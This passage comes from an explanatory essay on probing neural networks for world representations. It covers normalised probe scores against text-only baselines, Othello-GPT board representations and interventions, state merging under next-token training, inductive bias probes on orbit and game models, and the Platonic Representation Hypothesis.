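These are the $R^2$ values of the best possible predictions from $O$ and from $X$. The gap between them is the headroom. The network computes its representation from $X$, so no probe can beat the ceiling, by the same reasoning as in the data processing inequality. A probe can fall below the floor, if the representation has dropped some of the simple features or made them hard to read. The normalised score is the share of the headroom that the probe recovers:

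$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

Garg tried this on scGPT, a model trained on measurements of gene activity in single cells. Each example is one gene measured in many cells. The gene's counts vary partly because the cells differ and partly because the machine reads some cells less deeply than others, which makes their counts noisier. The target is a number that combines both sources of variation. The floor uses only the reading depths, and the ceiling uses the depths and the counts. Garg computed the target from one half of the cells and took the inputs from the other half so that the ceiling couldn't just recompute the target.

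In a dataset of about 10,000 human blood cells, a probe on scGPT reached an $R^2$ of 0.81. Depth alone reached 0.60, and the ceiling was 0.97:

$$\frac{0.81 - 0.60}{0.97 - 0.60} \approx 0.57$$

In a second dataset, pooled from several donors, the probe reached only 0.57. But the floor there was 0.13, with the same ceiling:

$$\frac{0.57 - 0.13}{0.97 - 0.13} \approx 0.52$$

scGPT's raw score is much higher on the first dataset than on the second, but its shares of headroom are nearly equal, at 57% and 52%. On a lung dataset, a raw score of 0.44 corresponded to 47% of the headroom, and on a breast dataset, 0.35 corresponded to 28%.

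Headroom can also disappear, and then no probe score is evidence of anything beyond the simple features. This can happen in two ways, both involving reading depth. When the readings are very shallow, the counts contain little information about how much the cells differ, so the ceiling falls towards the floor. The floor rises towards the ceiling when technical noise makes up most of the target, because depth alone then predicts it. Garg varied the two effects separately in a simulation and found that headroom stayed large only when the counts were informative and the target depended on real differences between cells.

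Someone has to choose $O$, and a richer set of simple features gives a higher floor. The floor and ceiling are usually estimates, though the estimates were close to the true values in two simulated settings where Garg could calculate them. Underestimating either one makes the representation look better than it is.

### Places, truth and users

Garg then went back to four published claims about language models, one of which concerns a board game and comes up in the next subsection. The other three are about text:

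- Gurnee and Tegmark claimed that Llama-2 represents the coordinates of places and the dates of people, works and news events. For New York City, where scores were lowest, they suggested that larger models may form a spatial model of the city.
- Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, claimed that true and false statements lie apart along a linear direction in a language model's activations, and that probes fitted to one set of statements carry over to others.
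- Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat. They took the results as evidence that the model builds an internal model of its user.

Garg set the floors without a language model, by training predictors on the probe's own training data using only counts of short runs of letters and, for statements and conversations, of words. The ceiling was harder to estimate, because predicting where a city lies from its name takes knowledge that the training data don't contain, so Garg set it to 1, the highest possible value. That choice can only lower a positive normalised score, but a better text-based predictor could raise the floor, so the shares below are approximate.

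| Target | Floor | Published probe score | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places (7B / 70B model) | 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 70% / 77% |
| US places (7B / 70B) | 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 63% / 75% |
| New York City places (7B / 70B) | 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.36 | below zero / 4% |
| Dates of news headlines (7B / 70B) | 0.45 | 0.56 / 0.75 | 21% / 54% |
| Truth: number comparisons to translations (13B / 70B) | 0.49 | 0.97 / 0.97 | 94% / 94% |
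| User's age | 0.98 | 0.98 | too little headroom |
| User's gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | too little headroom |

The claim about the world map holds up well. Spelling alone explains a surprising amount, since place names often reflect location, but the probes recover most of what remains. For New York, however, the smaller model's score is below the floor, and the larger model's is within the floor's margin of error (0.29 to 0.37). The larger model may simply make better use of borough names and numbers in the text. This is consistent with Gurnee and Tegmark's own check, in which probes did only slightly better than chance on boroughs that had been entirely held out.

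A truth probe's score is more informative when the probe is tested on a different kind of statement from those it was trained on. Within the sets of number comparisons ("larger than" and "smaller than"), wording alone predicts the label 97% to 99% of the time, so a high probe score there is little evidence that the probe detects truth. When Garg trained the text predictor on both of these sets and tested it on Spanish–English translations, it did no better than chance, while the published probes were right 97% of the time. Probes trained on statements about cities and their negations scored 96% and 99% on negated translations, where predictions from wording alone were again no better than chance.

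Some of the transfers failed. A probe for the 13B model trained only on "larger than" statements was right 7% of the time on "smaller than" statements, so it had learned a feature that correlates with truth in the first set and with falsehood in the second. The 70B model's probe trained on plain statements about cities was right 37% of the time on their negations. In both successful transfers, the probe was trained on a kind of statement together with its opposite, which suggests that a probe needs such pairs to find a direction for truth rather than one that only correlates with truth in the training set.

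The user probes do worst, since wording alone predicts all four attributes about as well as they do. This doesn't show that Llama-2-Chat lacks a model of its user. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat wrote the conversations by playing users with a given attribute, and the text was supposed to reveal that attribute. With floors between 0.92 and 0.98, a probe had little room to score higher. Settling the question would require conversations whose wording doesn't reveal the attribute.

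### The Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move flips every line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, turning them the player's colour. The list of moves therefore determines the board, but working out the colours means following all the flips.

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was only the names of the squares played, such as "A4", with no board or rules, and it had to predict a legal next move. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorising games can't explain this, because a version trained only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves still erred just 0.02% of the time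 on games from the full set.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues then trained probes to say whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, but nonlinear probes had error rates as low as 1.7%. To check whether the nonlinear probes were working out the flips themselves, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on a network with random weights, and its error rate was around 26%. A random network preserves some information about the moves, so the higher error is good evidence that training, and not just the probe, produced the representation of the board.

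Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found why the linear probes had failed. They replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move. A linear probe reached 99.6% on these relative colours, compared with about 75% on the absolute ones. Converting "mine" to "black" or "white" depends on whose turn it is, so the rule reverses on every move. A linear probe can't do this conversion because it only computes a weighted sum, but a small nonlinear network can.

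Garg's floor for this game uses which player placed a disc on each square and how long ago, but doesn't compute flips. The ceiling of 1 is exact here because the moves determine the board. For absolute colours, the floor is 0.80. The linear probe scores 0.74, which gives a normalised score of −0.30. For relative colours, the floor is 0.81 and the linear probe scores 0.99, recovering 92% of the headroom. Adding the network's vectors to the floor's features improved linear prediction of relative colours by 18 percentage points but did not improve prediction of absolute colours.

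Garg's nonlinear probe for absolute colours reached 89% accuracy, recovering only 45% of the headroom, the gap between baseline and perfect accuracy. The 98% accuracy that Li, Hopkins and colleagues reported would be about 90% of the same headroom, but their original probes were trained on more positions. Garg's low share probably reflects the small training set more than a fault in the network.

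*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the experiment to seven language models, including Mistral and LLaMA-2. An unsupervised method matched their representations to the board with up to 99% accuracy. The models also learned similar board features, so the result doesn't depend on a quirk of one small network.

### Changing the board inside the network

To test whether Othello-GPT uses its representation of the board to pick a move, researchers change that representation and see whether the output changes to match.

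Li, Hopkins and colleagues chose one disc and adjusted the network's vector in small steps until the probe reported that the disc had the other colour. If $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the probe's answer is from the altered board, each step is

$$z' = z - \alpha \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Changing one layer isn't enough, because later layers also draw on the unaltered vectors at earlier moves and partly restore the old board. They therefore repeated the change at every layer from a chosen one onwards, and then compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board.

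Nanda and colleagues needed only to add a multiple of the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction at each layer. To score the result, they took as many of the network's top predictions as there were legal moves on the altered board, then counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves missed. Without any intervention, the average was 2.72 errors per position. The gradient method reduced this to 0.12, and adding the direction reduced it to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction, which erases a disc, left 0.02 errors. Earlier experiments had shown that the network predicted legal moves even on altered boards that no real game could reach.

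This is much stronger evidence than a decoding score, because the network's moves follow the board that the probe reads, even in positions where no memorised game could help.

The board representation explains only part of how the network plays. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which a probe could read the complete board with the earliest layer at which the network's predicted moves were all legal. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in a game most squares are full, and the network may use a simpler rule, such as checking whether an empty square has the right neighbours. Yet interventions on late positions still worked, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the network apparently uses both the board representation and the simpler rule.

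### A copy of the input would also pass

If a network copied its input into a hidden layer without computing anything, a strong enough probe could still read from that layer any variable that the input determines. *When sufficiency is insufficient* (Kalburge and Lengyel, 2025) uses the term "readout fallacy" for concluding from such a result that the network computed the variable.

Their example is a network that estimates a quantity from two noisy cues. The ideal method computes a posterior, which gives the probability of each possible value given the cues. Earlier researchers trained such a network, froze its hidden layer and attached that layer to a larger network that also received a third cue. The larger network combined all three cues optimally, so the frozen layer seemed to represent the posterior. Kalburge and Lengyel point out that a "copycat" layer, which only passes on the two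 original cues, would do equally well.

One proposed test, the functional information bottleneck, trains two probes on the same layer, one to decode the posterior and the other to reconstruct the raw input. The first should succeed and the second should fail, because a network that has computed the posterior no longer needs the input details that don't affect it. Like the information bottleneck, the test requires a representation to be both sufficient and minimal, but it uses probes instead of estimating mutual information.

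On two tasks with fixed cues, the trained networks passed the first test but not the second: their inputs were about as easy to reconstruct as the copycat's. Kalburge and Lengyel also trained recurrent networks to track a moving quantity through noisy measurements. These networks discarded some of the older measurements, but the posterior was harder to read from the networks than from the copycat, and it became harder as training went on. Even with the hidden layer shrunk to five units, the networks encoded uncertainty no better than the copycat. They still performed their tasks well, so good performance wasn't evidence of the computation either.

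The meaning of a normalised score depends on whether copying the input can raise it. In the scGPT experiment, a layer that copied the depths and counts would reach the ceiling and score 100%, so scGPT's 57% measures how much usable information about the target it kept and can't establish that it worked the target out. In the experiments on place names, copying the text can't raise the score above the floor, because the floor is the score a probe gets from the text itself. A score well above that floor therefore means that the model added knowledge from its training or a computation.

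Requiring that the input can't be reconstructed is too strict for a whole language model, because its vectors determine the prompt. Kalburge and Lengyel also define a weaker standard, which allows a layer to keep the input as long as a linear probe can decode the posterior from part of the layer. Their small networks didn't consistently meet this standard either. On one task the copycat also met it, and on another the gap between linear and nonlinear probes was no smaller after training than before. Othello-GPT does much better on a comparable test. A linear probe can decode the relative board almost perfectly from its vectors, but gets only about 80% of squares right from a record of who placed each disc.

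## States that training merges because the task does not separate them

Othello-GPT's task was to predict a legal next move, and for that the board matters only so far as it decides which moves are legal. Here are two positions with five discs in one row and nothing else on the board. M is a disc of the player about to move, Y is one of the opponent's, and a dot is an empty square:

```
. Y M M M Y .
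. Y M Y M Y .
```

In state merging, a network treats inputs from different states of the world alike because its training task gave it no reason to separate them. For example, two game boards may differ in the colour of the middle disc in a row, yet both allow the player to move only at the two ends of that row. The colour will matter once discs arrive above or below the middle disc, but a network that only has to predict the next move can treat the two boards as the same without making its predictions worse.

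The price of merging two states $s_1$ and $s_2$ can be written down. A network that can't tell them apart does best by predicting the average of the two correct answers, and its loss rises by

$$\Delta L = P(S \in \{s_1,s_2\}) \cdot I(S;Y \mid S \in \{s_1,s_2\})$$

The first factor is how often either state comes up. The second is how many bits of information about the next token $Y$ the model would gain by knowing which of the two states it is in. For the two boards above, this second factor is zero. Suppose instead that two equally common positions have ten legal moves each, nine of them shared, and that players choose among the legal moves at random, as in Othello-GPT's training games. Merging these positions raises the prediction loss by 0.1 bits each time one of them occurs. If together they make up one position in a million, the average increase is a ten-millionth of a bit per move,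 so gradient descent has almost no error to correct.

Training doesn't merge two states just because merging them would leave the loss unchanged. A network with random weights already gives different inputs different vectors, and Nikolaou and colleagues proved that training almost never makes them exactly equal. Something has to shrink the difference until the rest of the network barely responds to it. One candidate is the order in which networks learn. Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026) that a network trained from small initial weights first learns the directions that account for most of the variance in the data. It therefore tends to settle into a low-dimensional representation that reflects the correlations between inputs and targets. Features that don't help predict the target stay small.

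### Neural collapse

Classifiers merge states within each class. In the last layer of a trained classifier, the vectors of each class's training examples tend to cluster around a single point, an effect known as neural collapse. *Information Theoretic Perspective on Representation Learning* (Pereg and Wand, 2026) describes the full pattern, in which the class centres also have equal length and lie as far apart as possible. With $M$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two centres is $-1/(M-1)$, so the centres of three classes are 120 degrees apart.

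This arrangement suits a classifier, which needs only the label. But it causes a problem if someone reuses a network trained to label photographs "dog" or "cat" to estimate how much each animal weighs. If two dogs have exactly the same vector $z$, any decoder $\mathcal{G}$ returns the same weight $\mathcal{G}(z)$ for both. Pereg and Wand use this argument to prove that fully collapsed representations are inadequate for estimating a quantity that varies within a class. They add that clusters that haven't shrunk all the way to a point may keep enough variation to estimate it. The collapse also concerns the last layer, so an earlier layer may still contain information about the weight.

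### Why legal next moves are a weak test

The problem is subtler in a network that predicts sequences, because a distinction that is irrelevant to the next token may matter ten tokens later. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, studied worlds with a finite list of states and fixed rules for which tokens are allowed in each state and which state each token leads to. They proved that a model has recovered such a world if its next-token predictions are valid in every situation. However, a model whose predictions are valid in nearly every situation may have recovered almost none of the world's structure.

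One example is a version of Connect-4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full, whether or not anyone gets four in a row. A model that always gives each column a probability of one in seven contains no information about the board. But if the columns are 1,000 discs high, they are rarely full, so this model predicts a legal move in more than 99% of states.

The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about formal languages, guarantees that for any two distinct states, some sequence of tokens is allowed from one but not the other. For one pair of Connect-4 boards with identical legal moves, the shortest such sequence had four moves, and roughly $8.8 \times 10^{27}$ sequences of 29 moves failed to separate the boards.

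Vafa and colleagues therefore built two tests from longer sequences. The compression test checks whether the model allows the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state. The distinction test checks whether the model finds the shortest continuations that separate two histories that lead to different states. The model that ignores the board passes the compression test trivially but finds none of the separating continuations.

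The researchers applied the tests to taxi routes. They generated turn-by-turn directions between the pick-up and drop-off points of real Manhattan rides, using a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and trained transformers to predict the next turn. The predicted turn was valid nearly 100% of the time, the models usually found the shortest route between two intersections, and their internal vectors seemed to encode the current location. But the models did badly on the new tests. When the researchers reconstructed a street map from the models' outputs, it contained streets with physically impossible orientations and flyovers over other streets.

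The models' route planning broke down when the researchers introduced detours. A detour can bring the car to a familiar corner by an unfamiliar series of turns. A network that has learned only which turns usually follow which may not recognise the corner, and so may be unable to continue from there. This failure is partly the reverse of merging, since the network treats one corner as several places depending on how the car got there. Measuring next-turn accuracy on ordinary routes does not reveal either this fault or merging.

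### The inductive bias probe

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, moved from testing a model on its original task to watching how it learns new ones. A small dataset is compatible with many rules, and a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to settle on some of them rather than others. If a network organises its inputs by the state of the world, then a few facts about some states should lead it to treat other inputs according to their state too. The inductive bias probe tests this as follows:

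1. Choose a world model, meaning a function $\phi$ that gives the true state $\phi(x)$ behind each input $x$. For Othello, $\phi$ turns a list of moves into a board.
2. Assign each state a label of 0 or 1 by a coin flip, so that any two inputs with the same state share a label. Draw 100 inputs with their labels. This is the dataset $D$.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on $D$, which means training it further on these examples. Call the resulting predictor $\hat{m}_D$.
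4. Repeat with fresh labels until there are 100 fine-tuned copies.
5. Run every copy on inputs it hasn't seen, and compare its predictions on pairs of them.

Two scores summarise the comparison. The inductive bias towards respecting state is

$$\text{R-IB} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[\hat{m}_D(X_i) = \hat{m}_D(X_j)] \;\big|\; \phi(X_i) = \phi(X_j)\big]$$

and the inductive bias towards distinguishing state is

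$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[\hat{m}_D(X_i) = \hat{m}_D(X_j)] \;\big|\; \phi(X_i) \ne \phi(X_j)\big]$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the two predictions match and 0 otherwise. R-IB is how often predictions agree for inputs in the same state, and D-IB is how often they differ for inputs in different states. Because even two coin flips agree half the time, Vafa and colleagues rescale each score so that an uninformative model gets 0 and a perfect model gets 1.

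The block-sorting robot shows what merging does to these scores. Its world has four states (red cube, blue cube, red ball, blue ball), and suppose its network ignores colour. It always gives identical blocks the same prediction, so its R-IB is perfect. Of the six pairs of different states, two differ only in colour and always get matching predictions, while the other four match half the time. The D-IB is

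$$1 - \frac{2 \cdot 1 + 4 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}}{6} = \frac{1}{3}$$

A network that separated all four states would get $\tfrac{1}{2}$, so the rescaled score is two thirds. A network that gave every block the same prediction would also have a perfect R-IB, but its D-IB would be 0.

Unlike an ordinary probe's score, these two scores reflect what the network relies on when it learns something new. They also depend only on whether two states are the same, not on how the states are labeled. The choice between "black" and "mine", which greatly affected the linear probes on Othello-GPT, therefore has no effect on these scores.

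### Planets without gravity

In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated planets orbiting a sun, divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and recorded the positions as a sequence of tokens. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion of these tokens to predict the next position. Its $R^2$ on new solar systems was above 0.9999, and its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from guessing that the planet would not move.

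In Newtonian mechanics, the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities determine the next position. The researchers fine-tuned copies of the transformer on 100 small datasets whose targets were simple functions of these quantities. Predictions of a continuous quantity rarely match exactly, so the researchers measured how close the predictions for two inputs were and compared this with an "oracle" model given the true state. The transformer often gave similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

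They also fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force on a planet, which by Newton's law is

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses, $r$ is the distance between the bodies and $G$ is a constant. They then ran a symbolic regression, an automatic search for a short formula, on the predicted forces in five random samples of solar systems. It found a different formula in each. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't involve distance at all, and another was $F \propto \sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m_1)$. When they ran the same search on the oracle's predictions, it found Newton's law all five times.

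The comparison with the oracle isn't quite fair. When the sun is far heavier than a planet, the planet's mass has almost no effect on its path, and the simulation left out the pull between planets. The orbit therefore carries very little information about that mass, which the force formula needs and which the oracle received directly. Vafa and colleagues reduced the problem by giving the transformer the correct force at two moments in every test system, so that only the distance remained to be accounted for within each system. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with masses drawn from the same range. The formula from that transformer was $F \propto m_1 / e^{r}$, which is still wrong, although the force does fall with distance. The missing information about mass can explain part of the failure, but probably not all of it.

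In a smaller test, three language models from mid-2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) received a planet's positions at 450 moments and the size of the force at ten of them, but were not told that those ten values were forces. Most of their predictions for the other moments were poor. Newton's law appears throughout the text such models train on, so the models had trouble connecting the law to unlabelled numbers.

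### Boards that allow the same moves

The orbit results show that a network can lack the expected inductive bias, but not which bias it has instead. To find out, Vafa and colleagues studied two simpler worlds, Othello and a "lattice". In the lattice, a walker moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of up to five positions. Moving left is illegal at the left end and moving right at the right end, but all three moves are legal everywhere in between. On a line of five positions, a network can therefore predict legal moves perfectly without separating positions 2, 3 and 4.

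They trained five kinds of network on each. On the five-position lattice every network's top prediction was always legal, and in Othello it was legal between 99.2% and 99.9% of the time, by the paper's table of results (its main text says about 90%). On short lattices the networks also did well on the inductive bias probe, but their scores fell as the number of positions grew. In Othello they scored as follows:

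| Network | Respects state | Distinguishes state, no pretraining | Distinguishes state, pretrained | Pretrained, boards with the same legal moves | Pretrained, boards with different legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Mamba | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
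| Mamba-2 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

Every kind of network was worse at distinguishing boards when it had been pretrained to predict moves than when it started fine-tuning from random weights. For some kinds this drop is hard to interpret, because a network with scattered predictions distinguishes almost everything, including inputs it should treat alike. The RNN without pretraining, for instance, scored only 0.23 for respecting state. The comparison is clearest for the transformer, which respected state about equally well with and without pretraining (0.70 and 0.71), while its score for distinguishing state fell from 0.84 without pretraining to 0.62 with it.

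The last two columns split the pairs of boards by whether they allow the same legal moves. All five networks separated boards with the same legal moves less well than boards with different ones, and all five showed a similar gap on the lattice. Merging by next move would produce this gap, though the scores of around 0.5 imply that the networks only partially merged boards with the same legal moves. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned networks to output the whole board. Many of the predicted boards had discs of the wrong colour but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true board.

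Similarity between states could produce some of the same pattern. Two boards with the same legal moves probably share more discs than two boards with different legal moves. A network that generalised from one board to similar boards would therefore confuse boards with the same legal moves more often, even if the legal moves themselves had no effect. The five-position lattice has a similar overlap, since positions with the same legal moves are 1.3 steps apart on average and positions with different legal moves are 2.3 steps apart. A sharper test would compare pairs of boards that differ by the same number of discs.

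The vectors still contain the board, since linear probes can read it from Othello-GPT almost perfectly. Vafa and colleagues' transfer tests support this. After fine-tuning to predict which colour had more discs, their pretrained transformer was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights. But the transformer often doesn't rely on the board when it has only 100 examples with arbitrary labels to learn from. Even a simple reader with a perfect copy of the board might do badly at distinguishing boards in that situation, because it would give similar boards similar labels. However, it would always give the same answer for the same board, whereas the transformer often gave different ones.

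### What Liu and colleagues changed

Next-token training alone does not explain the orbit result, because other networks trained to predict orbits do not all fail in the same way. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that the outcome depends on how the network receives positions and how many past positions it can use.

Each of the 7,000 bins has its own vector, which starts out random, so the vectors of two neighbouring bins are at first no more alike than those of two bins at opposite edges of the solar system. The network has to learn during training which bins are neighbours. Liu and colleagues fitted a linear map from the published transformer's bin vectors to the true coordinates, and the $R^2$ was about 0.86. The coordinates run from −50 to 50 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the sun). If all bins count equally, an $R^2$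 of 0.86 means a typical error of about 11 units, more than the distance from the sun to Saturn. The force depends on distance, so a network that represents positions this poorly would have difficulty computing it.

Finer bins also need more data. In a one-dimensional version of the task, with $V$ bins and $D$ training tokens, the error of the map followed

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33}$$

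By this formula, ten times as many bins require about 14 times as much data for an equally good map. But the bad map can't be the whole explanation. The original transformer predicted positions almost perfectly, so its later layers must have had much finer information than a linear map recovers from the bin vectors. Liu and colleagues accept that the network could in principle store positions nonlinearly.

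They then replaced the bins with the coordinates themselves. They added random noise to the past positions during training to stop small mistakes from growing when the network predicts from its own output. With a well-chosen amount of noise, this version predicted orbits better than the best one with bins at every dataset size they tried. Without the noise, it could do worse with plenty of data, which may be why Vafa and colleagues had tried continuous coordinates and gone back to bins.

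Even then, the network didn't represent forces accurately until Liu and colleagues shortened its context, the number of past positions it could see. They trained linear probes for the force and for the shape of the ellipse that the planet follows:

| Positions in context | $R^2$ for force | $R^2$ for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The short context led to a representation like Newton's, built on forces, and the long one to a representation like Kepler's, built on the geometry of the orbit. Some simple mechanics explains the difference. For a short time step $\Delta t$, the next position is approximately

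$$\vec{r}_{i+1} \approx 2\vec{r}_i - \vec{r}_{i-1} + \vec{a}_i\,\Delta t^2$$

where $\vec{a}_i$ is the acceleration, the force divided by the planet's mass. A network with only two positions can get the first two terms by simple arithmetic, and most of what remains to be worked out is the acceleration. With 100 positions the network has another option, which is to fit an ellipse to the past and continue along it.

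The networks with longer contexts, which fit an ellipse to the orbit, also made more accurate predictions, because noise in a single position matters less when there are many others. A developer who selected networks by prediction error would therefore choose the Keplerian one. That network stores the orbit in a form suited to a different calculation from Newton's, but it hasn't merged the states that Newton's law distinguishes, because in this simulation the ellipse and the planet's place on it determine the force.

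Several representations can satisfy the training objective, and the form of the input and the length of the context help determine which one a network learns. It is less certain how far this applies to the original experiment. Liu and colleagues simulated one planet at a time around a sun whose mass never changed, whereas in the data of Vafa and colleagues the sun's mass varied from system to system, and two positions aren't enough to infer it. Liu and colleagues also tested for forces with linear probes, so their result doesn't establish that a network with a short context would extrapolate Newton's law from a few examples.

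### Distinctions that matter only later

*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) provides evidence that networks trained on next-token prediction can keep more information than they need to predict the next token. The experiment used Mess3, a random process that moves between three hidden states and emits tokens along the way. The network receives only the tokens. An ideal observer of the tokens would keep a belief state, which is a probability for each hidden state given all the tokens so far. The three probabilities add up to one, so every belief state is a point in a triangle. The points that can occur form an intricate fractal.

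The researchers trained a transformer only to predict the next token. They recorded its residual stream (the running vector to which each layer adds its output) at every position of every input, then searched for a linear projection from these vectors onto the belief states. The projected vectors closely resembled the predicted fractal. During training, the resemblance was closer when the loss was lower.

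A belief state determines the probability of every possible continuation. Two belief states can give the same probabilities for the next token but different probabilities for the one after it. A network that represents belief states therefore keeps the kind of distinction that the two Othello boards illustrate.

This is compatible with the results of Vafa and colleagues for several reasons. One is that a network trained on sequences makes a prediction at every position, and in a transformer the vectors at earlier positions feed into later predictions, so information that is useless for the next token can still lower the loss further on. How strongly training preserves that information depends on how often it helps. In a process with a few hidden states, the same distinctions affect the loss repeatedly, but Othello and Manhattan have far more states, and most pairs are like the pair whose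 merger raised the loss by a ten-millionth of a bit.

The architecture may matter too. An RNN passes all its information about the past through a single vector, so on the lattice it has to keep the walker's exact position or its later predictions will suffer. A transformer can recompute the position from the full list of moves. This might explain Vafa and colleagues' finding that the transformer consistently did worse than the other networks on the lattice.

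The experiments also measure different things. The belief-state experiment tests whether a linear map can read the state from the network's vectors, and the inductive bias probe tests whether the network uses the state when it learns something new. Othello networks do well by the first standard and poorly by the second.

### When a merged distinction becomes relevant

Merging does no harm while the task stays the same. In *The Effect of Representational Compression on Flexibility Across Learning*, Whitefield and Summerfield (2025) studied what happens when the task changes. They used an extra-dimensional shift, in which a learner masters a rule about one feature and then has to learn a rule about a feature that used to be irrelevant. For the block-sorting robot, this would mean sorting by shape and then by colour. They varied the length of the first stage and found that both people and networks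 were less flexible after longer training on the first rule. Their analysis of the networks suggested that greater compression made the representation harder to reorganise later.

Rubruck and colleagues, from the same research group, propose a mechanism in which a feature that the network has shrunk produces almost no activity in the hidden layer. Gradient descent adjusts weights in proportion to that activity, so the weights that would restore the feature hardly change.

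They tested the idea on small networks that sorted imaginary bugs with three two-valued features. Some networks first learned a rule that needed one feature, and others a rule that needed two. The participation ratio, roughly the number of dimensions over which the hidden vectors spread, was 1.09 after the one-feature rule and 2.93 after the two-feature rule. Every network then learned a new task in which one feature gave the right answer for six of the eight bugs and the other two were exceptions. Towards the end of training, networks that had started with the one-feature rule classified 70.8% of the exceptions correctly, compared with 73.8% for the others.

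That difference is small, but a training schedule that introduced the exceptions gradually made the effect of compression clearer. It raised accuracy on exceptions by 5.1 percentage points in the networks that had learned the one-feature rule and by 1.8 points in the others. Rubruck and colleagues repeated the experiment with the hidden layer frozen at its initial random weights, so that neither first task could compress it. The schedule now helped both groups about equally (11.1 and 11.3 points). What the output weights learned from the first task therefore can't explain the earlier gap between the groups on its own.

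The same pattern appeared among 1,027 people. After the one-feature rule, the gradual schedule raised the share who had worked out both the rule and its exceptions by the end of training from 41.7% to 78.8%. After the two-feature rule, it raised the share from 51.4% to 73.4%. However, the researchers could estimate compression in people only indirectly, from reaction times.

Whitefield and Summerfield also tried a remedy, adding a reconstruction loss to the training objective. This penalises the network when its representation isn't good enough to rebuild the input, so dropping colour increases the loss even while shape alone decides the answer. The networks trained this way kept representations with more dimensions and lost less of their flexibility.

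## Whether broader training preserves more of the world

Like a reconstruction loss, training on more tasks could preserve details that the original task doesn't need, because a detail that is irrelevant to one task may affect the answer in another.

### How added tasks separate states

Suppose the block-sorting robot still puts each block in the bin for its shape, but now also wraps the glass blocks and prints each block's colour on a label. Only the red cubes are glass.

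| Block | Bin | Wrap it? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube | cubes | yes | red |
| Blue cube | cubes | no | blue |
| Red ball | balls | no | red |
| Blue ball | balls | no | blue |

A network that only chooses bins can merge the two cubes and merge the two balls. If all four blocks are equally common, its representation may leave one bit of uncertainty about which block it has. If the network must also wrap the blocks, it has to distinguish the red cube from the blue one. It can still merge the balls, which get the same answers in both tasks, so the average uncertainty can be as high as half a bit. Adding the task of printing labels forces it to distinguish the balls too, so it can no longer merge any of the blocks.

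In general, a network can merge two states at no cost only if every task $f_t$ has the same answer for both:

$$f_t(s_1) = f_t(s_2) \quad \text{for every task } t$$

Each new task adds a condition, so it can split a group of merged states but never join two groups.

The number of tasks matters less than which distinctions they require. If the robot had learned to print labels before it learned to wrap, the bin and label tasks would already have required it to distinguish all four blocks, and wrapping would have added no new distinction. A thousand more tasks about shape and colour would still let the network ignore a block's weight. No task can teach the network to distinguish states that produce the same input, and a very rare task may affect the training loss too little to teach it any distinction.

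### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, use the multi-task argument to help explain why they predict that neural networks trained on different kinds of data will converge on "a shared statistical model of reality". Fewer representations can support many tasks than can support a few, so broad training should lead different networks to similar representations. Predicting text counts as broad training, since the next word may depend on arithmetic, geography or the plot of a novel. They also argue that larger networks can get closer to the best representation, and that networks tend towards simple solutions. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects.

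One candidate for this shared model is a record of which events tend to occur together. Some networks learn by telling pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. Huh and colleagues show that, under idealised conditions, the dot product of two events' vectors then equals their pointwise mutual information, up to a constant:

$$\log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

This is high if events $a$ and $b$ occur together more often than they would by chance. If a camera and a writer each give every event its own record, the probabilities are the same in pictures and in text, so the vectors have the same geometry. The proof fails if two events leave the same record, as when the badly placed camera shows a parcel's row but not its column.

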